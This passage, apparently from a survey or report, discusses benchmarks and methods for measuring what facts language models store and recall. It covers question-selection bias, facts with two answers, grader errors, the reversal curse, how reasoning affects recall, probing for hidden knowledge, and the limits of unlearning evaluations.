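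Search brings the models much closer together. The fifteen scores range from 15.8% to 76.4% without search and from 60.0% to 83.8% with it. GPT-5 mini trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by 47 points without search but beats it by four points with search.

Since the two tests use different questions, the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of search. Many of the search questions require several facts, and Cheng and colleagues removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model would therefore score close to zero on the remaining questions with search off. With search on, it scored 60.0%, so its gain from search is much larger than the 29-point gap between its scores on the two tests. Haas and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, reporting in a single sentence that turning tools on produces nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified.

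### Questions chosen because models failed them

All three benchmarks favour questions that particular models got wrong. Without this selection, the leading models would soon score close to 100% and the scores would no longer distinguish them, but it is unfair to the models used to select the questions. Suppose two models each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 60%.

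Real cases are milder, but SimpleQA Verified shows signs of the same effect. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered incorrectly. On the finished set, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 scored 4.4 and 4.0 points lower, presumably because they share some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gaps in knowledge. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored slightly higher.

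Cheng and colleagues filtered questions with open-weight models, which is fairer to the commercial models on the leaderboard. Their benchmark still depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the provisional answers and grades the responses. A question that Gemini got wrong even with search stayed in the benchmark only if a person corrected the answer. This could favour Gemini models a little, though the human checks make a large advantage unlikely.

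Selecting questions that a model fails also selects bad questions. If the gold answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. If three of 100 questions have wrong gold answers and a model knows 80% of the rest, it fails about 19 of the good questions and all three bad ones. The share of bad questions then rises from 3% to 13% among those the evaluator keeps. This may partly explain why 12% of the questions failed Haas and colleagues' check for conflicting sources. Evaluators can remedy this by checking the answers after the selection, as the FACTS team did.

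Because of this selection, Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% is its accuracy on questions that five other models all missed. It probably knows the answers to a much larger share of the questions users ordinarily ask.

### Facts with two answers

SimpleQA's rules exclude any fact on which good sources disagree. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, ElephantBench, entirely from such facts. Each of its 1,094 closed-book questions has two verified answers, and the model is supposed to give both.

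The team wanted facts that few pages mention, so they began with web pages that a standard quality filter would exclude from training data. A language model compared related pages and picked out pairs that disagreed on a fact, such as a game's release date. Another model wrote the questions. A search agent then looked for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the results. The 1,094 questions come from 402 disagreements, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions.

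The prompt includes an instruction to give every value the model recalls if reputable sources differ. A response counts as complete recall if it gives both answers, partial recall if it gives one, and failed recall if it gives neither or adds a wrong one.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.38% | 45.25% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37% | 47.44% | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18% | 47.17% | 2.65% |
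| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.97% | 52.19% | 2.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.15% | 50.46% | 5.39% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |

If either answer had been enough, the top three models would have scored 97% or 98%. They nearly always recall one correct answer about these obscure facts, but nearly half the time they leave out the other.

Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910 and baptised the next day, which she considered her true birthday. Some websites give 27 August as her date of birth. A model that answers "26 August" is correct, but Pan and colleagues count its recall as partial. One site gave 14 January 2011 as the European release date of a *Kingdom Hearts* game, while another gave 11 January for "the west". In such cases, a precise question has one right answer, and ElephantBench tests whether the model also remembers a common error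 or a looser statement.

In other cases, sources disagree about what happened, and asking for a more precise answer doesn't settle it. Sources give 1817 or 1818 as Frederick Douglass's year of birth, and estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from 50 million to more than 100 million. A benchmark with one gold answer per question has to leave these facts out or mark some defensible answers wrong.

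The rule that every question needs a single answer is therefore too strict. A closed-book test needs the set of accepted answers to be fixed without the source document, and a set of one is the easiest to grade. With a larger set, a partial answer is hard to interpret, because the model may not have stored the missing answer, or it may have recalled it and left it out as unreliable. For example, Qwen3.5-4B gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, which shows that its weights held both, but with reasoning switched on it gave only one and wrote that no reputable source had another.

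Recall seems to depend on how often each account appears online. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public web collection. Complete recall was about 15 points higher when support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher. When the more common account had more support, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. These are only correlations, and the counts don't come from the tested models' own training data.

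The benchmark is also relevant to the problem of naming Harvard in a question about its name, because it has versions of its questions that describe the subject without naming it, such as "the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity." Across eight leading models, complete recall differed by only 0.65 points between the two versions, a difference that could easily be chance. Describing the subject instead of naming it may therefore reduce current models' recall very little, at least when the description is as clear as that one.

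### Mistakes by the grader

All of these tests use a language model to grade free-form answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades. But grading errors matter more when most answers are right. In their check, the third trainer lost 1.5 points out of 100 because the grader rejected correct answers, which was more than a quarter of all the points the trainer lost.

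To find such cases, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times with the randomness turned up, then read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. Cheng and colleagues average three grades for each answer and allow a grade of "unknown" when it is unclear whether the response matches the gold answer. They also tried grading with a panel of models from three companies and got the same ranking as with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

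ElephantBench is harder to grade, because the grader must find two answers and decide whether any other value contradicts them. The grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also one of the models tested. Its grades matched human grades on 90% to 93% of responses from four models. It marked more answers complete than people did for all four, by 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models and 2.0 points for itself. The extra half-point could be chance, but the top three models on ElephantBench are only 2.2 points apart, so their order is uncertain.

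### Current scores

Closed-book scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview got 42.7% of questions right in 2024, the best score in SimpleQA's original results. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right on the cleaned-up version, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most recent results for current models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the benchmark came out, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

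Artificial Analysis now ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a main score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Subtracting its main score from its accuracy suggests that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't in the top three for accuracy, where third place is 66%, so it can't have got more than about 12% wrong. It leads on the main score because it makes fewer errors, although Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

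The Claude results are labeled "default fallback", and an earlier entry for Claude Fable 5 lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback. This suggests that a second model can answer when the first doesn't. If that happened on any of these questions, the score reflects knowledge from two sets of weights.

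## Does a wrong answer mean the fact is not in the weights?

A model that gets a clear closed-book question wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it for that question. The wrong answer looks the same either way. For instance, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. An evaluator who asked only the second question would have concluded that GPT-4 didn't know how the two were related.

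### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who give this example in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. To control what the model had read, they invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about them. The name always came first for 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for another 30. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements work in either direction. Each fact appeared in many wordings, and the test questions used new ones.

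| Order in the training text | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than producing a name.

Given the description of someone from the name-first set, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Using larger models, a different model family or a bigger dataset didn't help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in its context.

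Berglund and colleagues took this to show a basic failure to generalise from training text. They suggested that it happens because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to predict B after A, but doesn't reward predicting A from B. Later work fits this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by training on text in both directions.

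The evidence from questions about real people is less clear. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. The pairs used for the reversed questions came from GPT-4's own answers when asked to name the parent, so its score at naming the parent was necessarily perfect for those pairs. Many parents of celebrities share their names with other people, so some of the reversed questions probably weren't self-contained.

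### Ten questions about each fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish, on a large scale, facts missing from a model's weights from facts that are stored there but not recalled. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

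| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia passage, which stops just before Paterson's name, or answer a question placed after the same passage |
| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Knowledge, reversed | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
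| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions again, each with four answer options |

Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and a search-based filter removed questions with more than one answer. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without. Reasoning ("thinking" in the paper) is text that a model writes before its final answer.

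If a model gives $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect answers to question $q$, its grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

Partly correct answers and refusals don't count. For a fact $f$, let $\mathcal{E}_f$ be the two encoding tasks and $Q_f$ the four knowledge questions. The model encodes the fact if

$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f : g(q) > \tau,$$

and it knows the fact if

$$\forall q \in Q_f : g(q) > \tau.$$

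With $\tau = 0.5$, a model counts as encoding a fact if it is right more often than wrong on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as knowing it if it is right more often than wrong on all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without reasoning, to give the model less opportunity to work out the answer. They test knowledge with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles. The last four columns show the percentage of facts with each profile.

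| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows the fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

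The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning they encoded but failed to recall 26–34%, and reasoning cut that to 11–12%.

How much a wrong answer reveals depends on the model. GPT-5 had encoded about 88% of the facts it didn't know without reasoning. For Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, the figure was 14%, so its wrong answers usually meant that the fact was missing.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. NanoKnow's closed-book scores were higher for frequent facts, and either storage or recall could explain the difference.

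Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reversed questions right for 74.0%. But when the questions came with answer options, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models link the two halves of a fact in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

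The multiple-choice result is weaker support for this than it looks. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can start from the band and recall its bassist, which turns the reversed question back into a direct one. Wikipedia facts, unlike the facts about invented celebrities, may also appear in both orders in the training data. The fine-tuned GPT-3 models showed no sign of a link in the untrained direction, and WikiProfile doesn't overturn that result.

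### Is the recall gap partly a product of the definitions?

The encoding test isn't fully closed-book, because it supplies about a hundred words of the source document, and a model might use them to infer an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling Gemini to reject guessable answers. The prompt's example is "South Africa" after a description of an airline as "based in Johannesburg". But the same prompt lists "tennis player" as an excellent choice after a passage that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional, and someone who had never heard of him could guess that with a little luck.

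Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't make most answers obvious. But GPT-5 is much better at reading comprehension and might infer more answers from them. Running the same test on Wikipedia pages about events after GPT-5's training ended would show how much it can infer or guess.

The other problem is that a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, and the results are independent. It would then encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. This 33-point gap is about the size of GPT-5's, even though recall is no harder than encoding in this example.

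Real questions about one fact aren't independent, but the published figures allow a rough correction. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded. The share it could recall in at least one direction is therefore

$$0.829 + 0.740 - 0.646 \approx 0.92.$$

Under this looser rule, the share of benchmark facts that GPT-5 encodes but can't recall without reasoning falls from 34% to about 7%. Most of the original 34% are facts that the model could recall when asked from one side but not from the other.

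The strict rule is better for someone who needs dependable answers. The looser rule is more useful for judging whether a failed question means the fact is missing from the weights, and it supports the paper's main point. GPT-5 often fails one question about a fact and answers another correctly.

The mismatch may also exaggerate the effect of rarity. In the same simple model, if the probability of passing each question is 95% for popular facts and 88% for rare ones, the encoding rates are 99.8% and 98.6%, but the knowledge rates are 81% and 60%. The gap in knowledge rates is wider because the language model has to pass all four questions.

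Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can use different weights for the same fact in different formats. A model that completes the passage but fails the question may therefore have never learned the fact for answering questions, rather than having a stored fact that the question fails to reach. The evaluator would see the same results in either case, but the remedy here would be more training on answering questions, not a better prompt.

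### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning provides further evidence that models get some questions wrong even though the facts are in their weights. It helped the models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but didn't know without reasoning, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues used the same four questions and the same rule for both groups of facts, so the mismatch between "any" and "all" can't by itself explain the difference. Reasoning also helped most where recall without it was weakest, narrowing GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

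Reasoning helps models answer questions like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which is surprising because such questions have no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B because their reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The questions were the 1,000 from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates.

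They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset. The gap often widened as $k$ grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of $k$. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, the model without reasoning should have caught up after enough attempts.

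A model given a hundred attempts can also get the answer right by guessing, especially when the answer is a year. If reasoning makes its guesses more varied, pass@100 will rise even if the model recalls nothing more. But more varied guessing should also make a model less consistent, and in the WikiProfile results, models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across eight attempts when they reasoned. This is evidence against varied guessing as the main explanation. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, did become less consistent.

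Gekhman and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is extra computation. Each additional word, whatever it is, gives the network another pass through its layers before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, adding more filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens and then lowered accuracy.

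The second mechanism is factual priming, in which the model recalls related facts that make the answer easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The team extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer to the question, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model did much better with these facts than with filler of the same length. However, it may have picked the answer out of the supplied facts, because the filter deliberately kept statements that mentioned the answer in some other connection.

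The paper attributes most of the benefit to the recalled facts, and they do add a lot over many samples. On a single attempt, however, filler seems to account for most of the benefit. In a related analysis, the paper reports Gemini's ordinary accuracy with reasoning as 27.9% and 56.9%, only one or two points above the filler scores.

Wrong facts recalled during reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions could cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and found a smaller difference.

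### Should a test of stored knowledge allow reasoning?

When a model reasons before answering, everything it writes comes from its weights and the question, so its answer meets the definition of parametric knowledge. A test that forbids reasoning would count as missing many facts that the model can produce with a little more computation.

But reasoning can also produce answers that training never stored. If the weights store a king's birth year and his age at his coronation, the model can work out the year of the coronation. That answer is as useful to a user as a remembered one, but it is a false positive for a researcher who wants to know whether a particular document left a trace in the weights. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, which suggests that derivation is a minor factor on these benchmarks. The comparison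 is rough, though, because fewer than a hundred questions involved several steps.

It is best to run the test with and without reasoning on the same weights and report both scores. The score without reasoning shows what the model recalls readily, and the score with reasoning shows what it can recall or work out. Researchers studying knowledge injection should also test held-out facts with reasoning on, to see how much of the gain comes from derivation or guessing. Using facts that nobody could derive, such as the name of a minor company's founder, avoids most of the difficulty of telling recall from derivation.

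### Right answers that never appear

Even many attempts may not bring out a fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge in a model's internal states that its answers don't show. They define knowledge by ranking. Take all the plausible answers to a question $q$ and pair each correct one with each incorrect one. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

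$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The score can come from outside or inside the model. The outside scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The inside score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state after it has processed a question and a candidate answer. The team trained the probe on a separate set of questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

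They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and they added the gold answer if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than every outside score for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative lead over the best outside score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

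In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The example has two right and four wrong candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking by probability put the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

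For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. A closed-book test would have missed these facts even if it had asked each question 1,000 times.

The result depends on what the probe has learned. It might give higher scores to answers that resemble the question, as "Volvo" does here, or that look like typical record labels. Some of its correct rankings would then come from these patterns rather than from what the model knows. One way to check would be to insert a wrong but realistic answer that the model hadn't generated and see how often the probe ranks it first. A right answer might also come first by luck when there are few other candidates.

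Ranking an answer highly is also easier than producing it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models preferred the right answer to a random alternative at least half the time, even in categories where they almost never generated it. Guessing between two options would be right half the time, so the weakest of these results may show no knowledge at all. *Inside-Out* uses a much stricter test, in which the right answer has to rank above every wrong answer the model generated. Even so, a fact that passes this test but that the model can't produce in 1,000 attempts isn't parametric knowledge in the behavioural sense. It does show that a model's failure to produce an answer doesn't prove the fact is missing from its weights.

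### What this means for unlearning

The difference matters most when a developer wants to remove a fact from a model. Failing closed-book questions after unlearning doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because the model would also fail if the training had only made the fact harder to recall. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) found signs of this in a model that, after unlearning, did badly on questions that named a person but could often still connect facts about that person when the questions left out the name. In another model, unlearning had also damaged knowledge of other subjects, so a wrong answer can also mean that the model has become worse in general.

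Wrong answers can't show that a fact has been removed from the weights, however many there are, although a correct answer that the model couldn't have guessed or derived shows that removal failed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the proper comparison is with a model retrained without the data in question. Such a model might still get some of the questions right, because other documents imply the answers, so zero isn't the right target score. Retraining a large model for this purpose is rarely practical, and without it a developer can report only that the model no longer answers the test questions, not that the information has left the weights.
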